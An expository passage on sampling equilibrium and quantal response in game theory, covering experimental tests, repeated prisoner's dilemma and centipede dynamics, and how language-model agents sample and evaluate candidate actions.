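A QRE player makes more mistakes when the expected payoffs are close together, whereas a payoff sampler makes more mistakes when the payoffs vary a lot from one opponent to the next, because her trials then depend more on luck. Once k is fixed, the payoffs of the game determine how often she makes mistakes. As Selten and Chmura note, there is no comparable theory for predicting λ in a new game, so researchers have to estimate it from the choices they want to explain.

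λ also depends on the units of payoff. Paying players in cents instead of dollars multiplies every payoff by 100, and the QRE stays the same only if λ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. Action sampling and payoff sampling give the same prediction in either currency.

### Small samples and noisy choice together

Osawa's sampling logit equilibrium combines limited information with noisy responses. Each player observes n opponents, calculates each action's average payoff against that sample, and then chooses according to the logit formula with parameter λ. In equilibrium, the players' choices have the same distribution as the population they sampled. The model approaches ordinary logit QRE as n grows and action sampling as λ grows.

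In the first example, combining the two theories gives a prediction further from Nash than either gives alone, not one halfway between them. Seven observations without noise give 69% for *a*, and so does λ = 3 with full information. Seven observations with λ = 3 give about 65%.

Osawa explains that this happens because logit probabilities depend on exponentials, so overestimating an action's payoff raises its weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Errors that average zero therefore still favour actions whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the others, an effect he calls the variance premium. In a game with two actions, this premium always favours the action with the lower expected payoff, so small samples make noisy players choose the worse action even more often. A second effect, the curvature premium, arises only when payoffs aren't a simple average over opponents,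 as in congestion, where each extra driver may slow a road by more than the last.

Osawa shows that, for large samples, the equilibrium is close to an ordinary logit QRE of a "virtual game", in which each action's payoff includes its premiums. A researcher who fitted QRE to such players could therefore get a good fit without noticing that the players had seen only a small sample. Osawa's results are theoretical, and he does not test the model on experimental data.

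### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma distinguishes the theories better than the first example does. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3. This is the book exchange with only one book per player.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

Under action sampling, nobody cooperates, because defecting is the best response to every sample.

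Under QRE, some players cooperate at any finite λ. The payoff from defecting is exactly 1 higher whatever the partner does, so the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + exp(λ)). This is 5% when λ is 3, 27% when λ is 1, and at most 50%, when players choose completely at random (λ = 0). Sampling logit equilibrium gives the same shares for any sample size, because defecting has the same advantage whatever actions a player samples.

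Payoff sampling allows cooperation in equilibrium only for some values of k, the number of times a player tries each action. With two trials of each action, cooperating has the higher total if the player met more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. One extra cooperator is enough, because meeting one adds 3 to the total and cooperating twice subtracts only 2. If x is the share of cooperators, this happens with probability 2x(1 − x) − 3x²(1 − x)². In an equilibrium with cooperation, this probability equals x, which is then about 28%. With three trials, the share is about 14%. Everyone defecting is an equilibrium for every k, and it is the only equilibrium with one trial or with four or more.

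The S(2) equilibrium also depends on the benefit to the partner. If the benefit falls from 3 to 2, the game has the same payoffs as Osborne's prisoner's dilemma, and when k is two, one extra cooperator is only enough for a tie. The only S(2) equilibrium is then for everyone to defect. The QRE doesn't change, because cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1. An experimenter could keep that loss fixed and vary the benefit to the partner. If people cooperated more as the benefit rose, this would count against a QRE of the game as written. It would not establish payoff sampling, though, because people who care about their partners would also respond to the benefit.

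These results assume that a player tries both actions equally often. When almost everyone defects, both actions give nearly constant payoffs, so a few trials of each are enough to show that defecting is better. A player who learns from others' experience may hear very little about cooperation if few people cooperate. Danenberg and Spiegler (2022), in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, model a player who hears about each action in proportion to its use. Using a normal approximation, they find that a share Φ(−c√n) of players cooperate, where c is the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit to the partner, n is the total number of reports a player hears, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

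In the game above, where c is one third, this is about 15% with 10 reports and 3% with 30. It never reaches zero, because two effects cancel out as cooperation becomes rarer. Payoffs vary less, which makes each report more informative, but players also hear fewer reports about cooperation. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that if players instead split their n observations equally between the two actions, cooperation disappears whenever nc² is greater than 8. Whether sampling can sustain cooperation therefore depends on how players collect their samples as well as on how many observations they have.

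### Twelve games played by 864 students

Selten and Chmura compared the theories in the largest experiment of this kind, which used six pairs of games. None of the games has a dominated action, and each has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players mix. They recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight, with four students in each role. Each group played one game for 200 rounds, and students faced opponents only from their own group. The students saw both players' payoffs at the start and learned their opponent's choice after every round, so they had the information needed to follow any of the procedures.

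The researchers measured each theory by the squared distance between its predicted frequencies and those observed in each group. Besides Nash equilibrium, QRE and the two kinds of sampling, they tested Selten's impulse balance equilibrium. In this theory, a player who would have earned more from her other action feels an impulse towards it, proportional to the amount she missed. Losses below the payoff she could have guaranteed herself count double. In equilibrium, the expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

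The original ranking, from best to worst, was impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected the study's computational errors in a comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, and found that Nash equilibrium was clearly the worst while the other four theories did about equally well.

The first of the twelve games shows how much the value of λ matters. Player 1 gets 10 from up and 9 from down if player 2 chooses left, and 0 from up and 10 from down if player 2 chooses right. Up is better by only 1 against left and worse by 10 against right, so a player 1 who observes seven opponents chooses up only if all seven chose left. The two players' payoffs always have the same sum, so by the same reasoning player 2 chooses left only after observing seven players who all chose down. If p is the share of up and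 q the share of left, then p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷. The table gives the solution and the corresponding calculations for the other theories.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Students' choices** | 8% | 69% |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 9% | 91% |
| **Action sampling, seven observations** | 6% | 66% |
| **Payoff sampling, k = 6** | 7% | 64% |
| **QRE, λ = 8.84** | 7% | 88% |
| **QRE, λ = 1** | 4% | 63% |

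Selten and Chmura had reported 8.84 as the best value of λ. With λ that high, QRE is almost the same as Nash equilibrium and makes the same large error for left. With λ equal to 1, QRE is about as close to the students' choices as the sampling theories are. In the reanalysis of these games and some older ones, the estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, so the original value was much too high. QRE had ranked below the sampling theories partly because of this mistake.

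Selten and colleagues replied that it was an exaggeration to say that the four theories did equally well. Using a different statistical test on the corrected results, they found that payoff sampling fitted better than QRE over all twelve games at the 5% significance level, while action sampling did so only at the 10% level. Payoff sampling's advantage came from the six constant-sum games, where it was significant at the 0.1% level. In the other six games, payoff sampling and QRE did not differ significantly. They found no overall difference between payoff sampling, action sampling and impulse balance. The evidence for payoff sampling over QRE is therefore modest, although the evidence against Nash equilibrium is strong.

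The researchers also disagreed about why impulse balance did well. Brunner and colleagues found that it fitted an earlier game with a safe and a risky action especially well because it counts losses double. When they counted losses double in the other theories too, those theories fitted slightly better than impulse balance. Selten and colleagues replied that the same change made Nash equilibrium and both kinds of sampling less accurate in their own twelve games. They also objected to estimating parameters from small data sets. The data for one set of older games came from only eight independent groups, compared with 108 in Bonn. Across the four analyses, the best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12, which is hard to explain in such simple games if the number is supposed to describe people's memory.

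A theory with more parameters can also fit better without describing people better. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a version of QRE in which the two players' choices may be correlated. It fitted the students' choices in the twelve games much better than logit QRE did, and the researchers also used it for language models playing the same games. But its main version has a separate parameter for each action of each player, so it has four parameters in a game with two actions each. The frequencies of the four possible outcomes must add up to one, which leaves only three independent numbers to explain, so a close fit is not very surprising.

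### How much people take from a shared resource

Games with dominated actions provide a different test. In the shared resource experiment that Cárdenas and colleagues reanalysed, taking the maximum of 8 units was always a student's best choice, but fewer than 1% of the students did so every time. They did not gradually learn to take the maximum either, averaging 5.2 units in the first five rounds and 5.3 in the last five. Action sampling cannot explain this behaviour, but S(1) and QRE both predict that people will use all eight levels.

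Cárdenas and colleagues also looked at an older experiment by Ostrom and colleagues, in which 56 people played in groups of eight for ten rounds. Each person had ten tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool. In the Nash equilibrium each person puts eight tokens in the pool, but the group would earn the most if the average were 4.5. The table shows how often people chose each number of tokens.

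| Tokens in the pool | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choices (%)** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 20.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 |
| **S(1) (%)** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| **QRE, λ = 18.2 (%)** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 19.9 |

Both theories are fairly accurate here, although neither predicts that people will choose nine tokens so much less often than eight or ten. S(1) has no parameter to adjust. QRE has one, λ, and its best value is 18.2 here but 0.09 for the students in the first experiment, about 200 times lower. With λ at 0.09, QRE predicts the frequency of every level in the first experiment to within 2.3 percentage points, while S(1) is wrong by up to 5.4. QRE fits both experiments better than S(1) when λ is estimated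 separately for each. With a single λ for both, QRE's total squared error is 0.078, compared with 0.022 for S(1).

Cárdenas and colleagues argue that two groups of college students playing similar games are unlikely to differ so much in rationality. This is reasonable, but the factor of 200 may exaggerate the problem. λ depends on the units of payoff, so the two estimates are hard to compare unless the payoffs were on the same scale. The comparison with a single λ has the same weakness. Even with a single λ, the theories' errors did not differ significantly in a group-by-group test over both experiments together. QRE did better in the first experiment and S(1) in the second.

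S(1) was much less accurate for villagers who managed a shared resource in their everyday lives. S(1) makes the same prediction for them as for the students in the first experiment, because both groups played the same game. But the villagers took the minimum 12% of the time, twice as often as the students, and the squared error of S(1) was about four times as large. The best-fitting λ in QRE was zero for the villagers, which would mean that they ignored their payoffs and chose at random. Cárdenas and colleagues prefer a more plausible explanation, that the villagers followed norms of restraint. An agent that cares about others can therefore look like a noisy player in QRE, or like a payoff sampler who happened to get good results from taking little.

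### Finding out which procedure a player uses

Since several theories predict similar frequencies, a good fit to those frequencies cannot show which procedure produced them. One alternative is to predict each person's next choice. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, tried this for the 864 students in Bonn. They turned the theories into rules that predict a student's choice in each round from what had happened to her in earlier rounds. They compared these rules with simple alternatives, such as assuming that she would repeat her last choice or choose at random.

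The rule based on payoff sampling did worse than both of these alternatives. The rule based on action sampling reproduced the overall frequencies well when simulated players used it against each other, but it predicted individual choices no better than the overall frequencies did. Self-tuning experience-weighted attraction was the most accurate rule for individuals, but it was less accurate than action sampling for the overall frequencies. It scores each action by what the action earned or would have earned, and gives recent rounds more weight when opponents change their behaviour. Payoff sampling was among the worst theories for describing individual students in these games, although it was among the best for describing the population. The students could see what they would have earned from the other action, which may have given them little reason to rely on payoff sampling.

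Another way to distinguish the theories is to change the game in ways that affect the predictions of only some of them. The table shows the share of players who choose *a* under three changes to Osborne and Rubinstein's first example, with the sample sizes and λ held fixed.

| | Original game | All payoffs divided by 10 | 3 added to both payoffs against *b* | *b* listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
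| **Nash equilibrium** | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Action sampling, seven observations** | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| **Payoff sampling, k = 6** | 68% | 68% | 65% | 64% |
| **QRE, λ = 3** | 69% | 56% | 69% | 64% |

In the original game, an experimenter would need several thousand independent choices to distinguish 68% from 69%. Dividing the payoffs by 10 changes only QRE, because it shrinks the differences in expected payoff. Adding a constant changes only payoff sampling. Listing *b* under two names changes both QRE and payoff sampling, because a QRE player gives each copy its own chance of being chosen by mistake. An action-sampling player knows the copies are the same and just divides her choices of *b* between them.

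The Bonn experiments already tested the added constant in six pairs of games, with mixed results for payoff sampling. Such a test also assumes that people keep the same k or λ when the game changes. Estimates from human experiments vary widely, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

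## What sampling equilibrium predicts when a game is repeated

Game theorists call two different situations "repeated". In one, members of a large population play the same stage game repeatedly, against a new opponent each time. In the other, the same two players meet for many rounds and can react to what happened earlier. Payoff sampling equilibrium applies unchanged to the first situation, because each trial in the model is already against a new opponent. In the second, players have to try out whole strategies for the match instead of single actions. Sampling can produce cooperation in both situations, including in games where Nash equilibrium allows none.

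### How a population of samplers changes

An S(k) equilibrium describes a population whose mix of actions has stopped changing. To study how a population gets there, Sethi supposes that in any short period a few players leave and newcomers replace them. The newcomers choose by payoff sampling, so the share of players who choose action a changes at the rate

α′(a) = w(a, α) − α(a),

where w(a, α) is again the probability that a wins a newcomer's trials. The first term counts arrivals and the second counts departures. One unit of time is the average time a player stays in the population. This is the payoff sampling dynamic, and it is at rest exactly when the population is at an S(k) equilibrium.

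Some of these rest points are poor predictions, because a small disturbance would move the population away for good. Sethi therefore asks whether a rest point is stable, meaning that a population that starts close to it stays close and eventually returns to it. With two actions, a rest point is stable if each action's share grows when it is slightly below its rest-point value and shrinks when it is slightly above. With more actions, Sethi approximates the dynamic near the rest point by a matrix. Small disturbances die out if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, and some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

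In the book exchange, two people each decide how many of their two books to give away. The Nash equilibrium, in which everyone keeps both books, fails this test. Suppose a small share ε of people give some away. A newcomer tries giving one book and giving two, and giving will look best to her if she meets a giver on either trial. Her chance of becoming a giver is therefore about 2ε, while givers leave at a rate of only ε, so giving spreads. In Sethi's simulation, a population in which 98% of people gave nothing moved quickly to the other, stable equilibrium, where 48% give at least one book.

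Sethi's three-player prisoner's dilemma works similarly, because each trial of cooperation is against two opponents, either of whom could be a cooperator. Universal defection is unstable, and the population moves to the equilibrium with 28% cooperation.

Sampling can also make people less cooperative than Nash equilibrium predicts. Sethi's lectures *Rationality and Complexity in Games* (2019) consider three people who can each contribute one unit to a public good that pays everyone μ per unit contributed. If μ is between one half and one, contributing is strictly dominated, but 28% of people contribute in the stable equilibrium. If μ is above one, contributing is the best action whatever the others do, but only 72% contribute. Someone who tries contributing when the others don't, and tries keeping her unit when they do, may wrongly conclude that keeping it is better.

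### The prisoner's dilemma against changing opponents

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the number of trials matters a great deal. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, describe the game with two positive parameters, g and l. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, where g is the extra gain from exploiting the cooperator. The cooperator gets −l, where l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Osborne's version of the game has g = l = 1. If cooperating instead lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3, then g = l = ½.

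Let p be the share of cooperators. With one trial of each action, a newcomer chooses to cooperate with probability p(1 − p), as before, so the dynamic is

p′ = p(1 − p) − p = −p².

Cooperation dies out from any starting point and for any values of g and l, as Sethi had already shown, but it does so slowly. The equation's solution is p(t) = p₀/(1 + p₀t), where p₀ is the initial share. Starting from 50%, cooperation takes 8 units of time to fall to 10% and 98 units to fall to 1%.

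With k trials of each action, a newcomer has k chances to meet a rare cooperator while cooperating. If she meets one, her total from cooperating is 1 − (k − 1)l, compared with 0 from defecting, so cooperation looks better if l is below 1/(k − 1). The chance that she chooses to cooperate is then about kp when the share of cooperators, p, is small. This is more than p, so cooperation spreads and universal defection is unstable. If l is above 1/(k − 1), she needs to meet at least two cooperators for cooperation to look better, which is so unlikely when cooperators are rare that cooperation dies out.

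Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich prove that if both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), the population reaches the same state from any starting mix that includes both actions, with between 28% and 50% of players cooperating. Under this condition, cooperating gives a newcomer the higher total payoff exactly when the newcomer met more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting.

For k = 2, this can happen in two ways. Both of her opponents cooperated when she cooperated, and at most one did when she defected, which has probability p²(1 − p²). Or exactly one cooperated when she cooperated and none did when she defected, which has probability 2p(1 − p) × (1 − p)². The dynamic is

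p′ = p²(1 − p²) + 2p(1 − p)³ − p.

Setting p′ to zero and dividing by p gives 3p³ − 6p² + 5p − 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is the 28% already found for the version with g = l = ½. At that share, the first case has a probability of about 7% and the second about 21%. The equilibrium is stable because p′ is positive below the 28% share and negative above it.

The same calculation for other values of k gives the following shares.

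| Trials of each action (k) | g and l must be below | Share who cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 41% |

The share rises with k because ties become rarer. With many trials, the newcomer almost always meets more cooperators on one side than the other, and each side is equally likely to have more. But each row of the table describes a different set of games. In any one game, l stays the same while 1/(k − 1) falls as k rises, so defection always becomes stable again when k is large enough. If l is 0.3, for example, universal defection is unstable with two, three or four trials and stable with five or more.

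### Do people cooperate as the model predicts?

Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich expect people to use small samples, because further trials take money and effort. For k = 2 or 3, they show that cooperation depends mainly on l. Between 24% and 33% of players cooperate if l is below 1/(k − 1), however large g is, and none cooperate if l is above it.

They compare this with Mengel's (2018) meta-study of 29 laboratory sessions from 16 papers, in which subjects played the prisoner's dilemma as a one-shot game with strangers. Subjects cooperated 37% of the time on average, and cooperated less when l was higher, but g made no difference. QRE predicts that cooperation falls as either l or g rises. Theories in which people care about fairness or reciprocity also predict that cooperation falls as g rises. Payoff sampling predicts only a small effect of g. For example, with two trials and l below 1,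 raising g from below 1 to above 1 lowers predicted cooperation from 28% to about 24.5%.

The agreement on g and l is good evidence for the model, but the agreement on the level of cooperation is weaker than it looks. The median l in the 29 sessions was 1, so at least half of the sessions had an l of 1 or more. In those sessions, the model predicts no cooperation with two or three trials if players break ties at random. Even if 33% of players cooperated in all the other sessions, the average would be below 17%, less than half of what Mengel found. The model also predicts a sudden fall in cooperation when l reaches 1/(k − 1). The fall would look gradual only if people used different numbers of trials.

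In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) allow sample sizes to differ within a population. In their game, a buyer and a seller each choose whether to insist on a good price or give way. Most evolutionary models predict that one side will always insist and the other will always give way. With small samples, both sides can instead keep mixing the two actions, and negotiations often fail. Newcomers can also learn from the payoffs of existing players, so they do not have to run the trials themselves.

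The subjects in Mengel's sessions may not have sampled at all. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich suggest that their predictions might fit better in "black box" experiments, where people see only their own payoffs and do not know the rules of the game. Sampling is one of the few procedures those people can use.

### Trying out whole strategies

When the same two players meet for many rounds, a strategy for the entire match naturally takes the place of a single action. A newcomer tries each strategy in one match, each time with a different partner, and adopts the one with the highest total payoff. *Stable sampling in repeated games* (Sethi, 2021) applies payoff sampling in this way to games with a fixed number of rounds. It characterises the stable equilibria of symmetric games and uses the results to study cooperation and coordination over time. The article followed a working paper, *Procedural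 Rationality in Repeated Games* (2020).

The number of possible strategies is a serious difficulty. In a game with two actions and T rounds, a strategy specifies a move for the first round and for every sequence of the partner's earlier moves. That makes 2ᵀ − 1 instructions, each with two possible values. There are 8 strategies for two rounds, 128 for three and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. Nobody can try that many, even in imagination, so the predictions depend on which strategies players consider.

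A small example, calculated here from the definitions and not taken from the literature, shows how sampling can affect play when players consider only two strategies, Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat. With Osborne's payoffs, the totals over ten rounds are as follows.

| | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always Defect** | 12 | 10 |

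A newcomer who tries each strategy once will prefer Tit-for-Tat exactly when she meets another Tit-for-Tat player while trying it. Her payoff is then 20, which is more than the 12 or 10 she could get from the other strategy. Otherwise it is 9, which is less than either. If x is the share of Tit-for-Tat players, she therefore adopts Tit-for-Tat with probability x. The population's mix never changes, so every mixture is an S(1) equilibrium. None of these equilibria is stable, because nothing brings the population back after a disturbance.

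With two trials of each strategy, one Tit-for-Tat partner is enough. Such a newcomer gets at least 20 + 9 = 29 from Tit-for-Tat and at most 24 from Always Defect. She adopts Tit-for-Tat with probability 1 − (1 − x)², so

x′ = 1 − (1 − x)² − x = x(1 − x).

This is positive whenever both strategies are in use, so Tit-for-Tat takes over the population. Starting from a share of 1%, it reaches 50% after about 4.6 units of time and 99% after about 9.2.

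Two Tit-for-Tat players each earn a total of T, and two defectors each earn 0. When a defector meets a Tit-for-Tat player, the defector earns 1 + g and the Tit-for-Tat player earns −l. Every mixture of the two strategies is an S(1) equilibrium if T is greater than 1 + g. Sampling twice leads everyone to Tit-for-Tat if T − l is greater than 2(1 + g). With g = l = 1, the first condition requires at least three rounds and the second at least six.

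Both strategies are also symmetric Nash equilibria of this restricted game. In the ten-round version, Tit-for-Tat has the higher average payoff only if more than one ninth of the population uses it. If players moved towards whichever strategy had the higher average payoff, a population that began with 5% Tit-for-Tat would end up defecting, whereas under sampling with k = 2 it would end up cooperating.

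### Adding more strategies

Tit-for-Tat's success depends heavily on players having only one alternative. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, made a similar criticism of Robert Axelrod's well-known simulation, attributing the success of cooperative strategies to restrictions on the set of strategies. In Nachbar's own simulations of the game with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation eventually disappeared, although some of it could last for a long time.

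The most obvious missing strategy is one that follows Tit-for-Tat for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth. It earns 21 against Tit-for-Tat and 19 against itself, while Tit-for-Tat earns 20 against itself and 18 against the new strategy. These four totals have the same order as the payoffs in a single prisoner's dilemma. If a population contains only these two strategies and players try each one once, the share x of Tit-for-Tat therefore follows x′ = −x², and cooperation in the last round slowly disappears.

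People do learn to play in roughly this way. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) studied prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round and found that threshold strategies emerged, in which a player cooperates up to a certain round, as long as her partner does too, and defects afterwards.

Under sampling, cooperation does not necessarily unravel round by round, as it does in backward induction, even when players can choose any threshold. A two-round game is enough to show this. Suppose players can defect throughout, cooperate once and then defect, or play Tit-for-Tat. The totals below are also a new calculation.

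| | Partner defects throughout | Partner cooperates once | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect throughout** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Cooperate once** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Let d, c and t be the shares of players who use these strategies, in the order of the table. Cooperating once wins if it earns 5, which has probability t. It also wins if it earns 3 while defecting earns 2 and Tit-for-Tat earns less than 4, which has probability cd(1 − t). The equilibrium condition is therefore c = t + cd(1 − t). Tit-for-Tat can win outright or tie with defecting, and its condition is t = t(1 − t)(1 + d)/2 + cd²/2.

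One solution is for everyone to defect, but it is unstable. In the other, which is stable, 57.5% of players defect throughout, 28.2% cooperate only in the first round and 14.3% play Tit-for-Tat. About 42% of players therefore cooperate in the first round. Only 6% cooperate in the second, because only Tit-for-Tat players whose partners cooperated in the first round do so.

In a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, nobody cooperates in an S(1) equilibrium. Adding one round changes this because newcomers try two cooperative strategies, which gives them two chances to meet a cooperative partner. The calculation leaves out five of the eight possible strategies, so its percentages are only illustrative.

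### The centipede game

The centipede game has far fewer strategies, which makes longer matches easier to analyse. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. A player who passes gains if her opponent passes next, but would have done better to stop if her opponent stops next. By backward induction, player 1 should stop immediately, and she does so in every Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if the game lasted a few more turns.

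Osborne and Rubinstein show that immediate stopping becomes rare in any S(1) equilibrium as the game gets longer. Suppose each player has T opportunities to stop, and let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 stop at their first opportunity. Player 1 has T other strategies, and each does better than stopping immediately unless the opponent in that trial stops at her first opportunity. Stopping immediately does best only if the opponent stops at her first opportunity in all T trials, so p = qᵀ.

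If p were one half with T = 100, q would have to be above 99%. But apart from rare ties, stopping at the first opportunity can win for player 2 only if her opponent in that trial did not stop immediately, which has probability 1 − p. This limits q to about one half, contradicting the requirement that it be above 99%. As T grows, p must approach zero, and with ten opportunities each it is already no more than about one in six.

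Osborne and Rubinstein have doubts about this solution to the paradox. In their shortest version of the game, player 1 can stop, which gives player 2 nothing, or pass, which lets player 2 choose between stopping for 3 and passing for 2. Player 2 should stop. But if player 1 passed when player 2 tried passing, and stopped when player 2 tried stopping, player 2 compares 2 with 0 and decides to pass. She overlooks that she only gets to choose when player 1 has passed. Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that the equilibrium makes sense in this game only if neither player understands its structure.

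This is a serious objection for anyone who can read the rules, including a language model with the rules in its prompt. It matters less for a player who commits to a plan, plays whole matches with it and looks only at the total payoff. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, point out that a player always knows her own payoff, which makes this approach easier than learning the opponent's strategy, because a match that ends early doesn't reveal what the opponent would have done later.

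Sandholm and colleagues study how play changes in two large populations, one for each role. Passing lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her opponent's by 3. They break ties in favour of stopping sooner, which makes cooperation as difficult as possible. With this rule, play is at a rest point when everyone stops at the first opportunity. But if players try each strategy once and the game has at least three turns, any small amount of cooperation grows and moves play away from that point.

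For games of three to six turns, the researchers prove that exactly one other rest point exists and that it is stable. Their numerical results for up to 20 turns follow the same pattern. Players nearly always pass until the last few turns, and the length of the game hardly affects how many turns before the end they stop. At any rest point other than immediate stopping, more than 96% of matches reach one of the last five possible endings.

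The table shows the stable shares in a game of four turns, two for each player.

| | Stop at first turn | Stop at second turn | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, k = 1** | 11% | 50% | 38% |
| **Player 2, k = 1** | 34% | 42% | 24% |
| **Player 1, k = 32** | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| **Player 2, k = 32** | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Player 2 has the last turn, and passing there lowers her payoff by 1 and benefits only her opponent. Yet sampling equilibrium predicts that 7% of players in that role never stop when they have tried each strategy 32 times. On average, never stopping yields 0.21 less per match than stopping at the second turn. But the difference between two averages of 32 matches has a standard deviation of 0.37, so never stopping has the higher average about 28% of the time. Players choose it less often than that because its average must also exceed that of stopping at the first turn.

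Immediate stopping becomes stable only once the number of trials exceeds roughly the number of turns. Even then, in the four-turn game with up to 100 trials, fewer than 0.01% of starting points lead there. For many values of k above 34, the population cycles instead of settling down. With 100 trials, the share of player 1s who pass at the first turn rises and falls between 28% and 70%. An S(k) equilibrium still exists in these cases, but it would poorly predict what people do at any given time.

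### Trying single actions on the same partner

The model fails if a player tries single actions within one match, because her trials change how her partner behaves. For example, if the partner plays Tit-for-Tat and the player tries cooperating and defecting three times each, the result with Osborne's payoffs depends on the order of her trials.

| Order of trials | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting | Action that looks better |
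|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate three times, then defect three times | 6 | 5 | Cooperate |
| Defect three times, then cooperate three times | 4 | 5 | Defect |
| Alternate, beginning with cooperation | 2 | 9 | Defect |

When she alternates, her partner responds to each cooperation by cooperating in the next round, so every defection earns her 3. Every cooperation after the first meets a defection and earns nothing. She concludes that defecting is worth 3 per round, but if she keeps defecting she will earn 3 once and then 1 in every later round, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned her 2 per round.

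In an S(k) equilibrium, the order of the trials does not matter because each trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. A single partner who reacts to the player's moves does not provide such draws. For example, if the partner plays grim trigger, the player's first defection makes the partner defect for the rest of the match, so any good result from cooperating earlier no longer indicates what cooperating will earn when she chooses.

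The problem gets worse if both players are sampling. If they try the two actions in the same order, they cooperate in the same rounds and defect in the same rounds. Each gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both decide to cooperate. If they use opposite orders, each gets 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both decide to defect. Neither result is evidence of how often people in a wider population cooperate.

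A player can avoid these problems by trying a whole strategy in each match, with a new partner every time, because the strategy's payoff then reflects how the partner reacts to it. A language-model agent could do this with real trials only if it played many matches and someone added a record of the results to its prompt.

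## Which actions a language-model agent tries, and how it judges them

A payoff sampler tries every action the same number of times and adopts the one with the highest average payoff. Someone could program a language-model agent to do this, but most of the agents that researchers have built and tested do not. They often consider only a few of the available actions, predict the results instead of observing them, or settle on one action before testing the others enough.

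### Three meanings of "sampling"

In the simplest sense, a language model samples when the software draws one reply, token by token, and a program reads an action from it. This gives the agent no information about the payoff from any action. Asking the same question many times may show how often the model chooses each action, if the replies are independent, but not which action has the higher payoff.

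An agent can also draw several candidate actions and choose among them. This resembles the virtual experimentation of Osborne and Rubinstein, in which a player tries out actions in her mind, but only if the agent imagines a result for each candidate. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) instead ranks candidates by the probability the model assigns to their wording, so the score doesn't include payoffs. It prompts the model for a list of actions in one reply, because drawing single actions repeatedly tends to produce the same one. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably fix this, since two replies can differ in wording and still name the same action.

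Finally, an agent can try actions in real rounds and see what payoffs they give. This most closely matches the procedure Osborne and Rubinstein described in 1998.

| What the agent samples | What it learns about payoffs | Relation to payoff sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Nothing | None |
| Several candidate actions, with an imagined result for each | What the model predicts | Virtual experimentation, if each result is a separate draw and the draws are accurate on average |
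| Actions in real rounds | What each action earned | The original procedure, if every action gets the same number of trials against new opponents |

### Agents that imagine the results of their actions

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that use language models to predict what will happen next, describes a common design as "propose–simulate–score". The agent proposes a few actions, a language model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule selects the best action.

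Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this design in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating food or putting objects away. At each step, their agent samples eight actions from the model at a temperature of 1 and keeps the four most frequent distinct ones. The same model predicts the result of each action and uses that prediction to rate the action from 1 to 9, and the agent takes the highest-rated action. The agent will therefore seldom evaluate an action that the model seldom generates, however good that action is.

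Chen and Chen measured what the predictions add by giving three models 1,590 separate decisions, each with four fixed options, and changing only the note beside each option. The table shows how often each model chose the best option.

| Note beside each option | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
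| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models made good use of true results, but their own predictions made almost no difference. Over whole games, however, the predictions raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same rate as with true results. About two thirds of that gain also appeared when the note only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly remind the model of what it already knows. If so, an imagined trial gives the agent much less new information than a real one.

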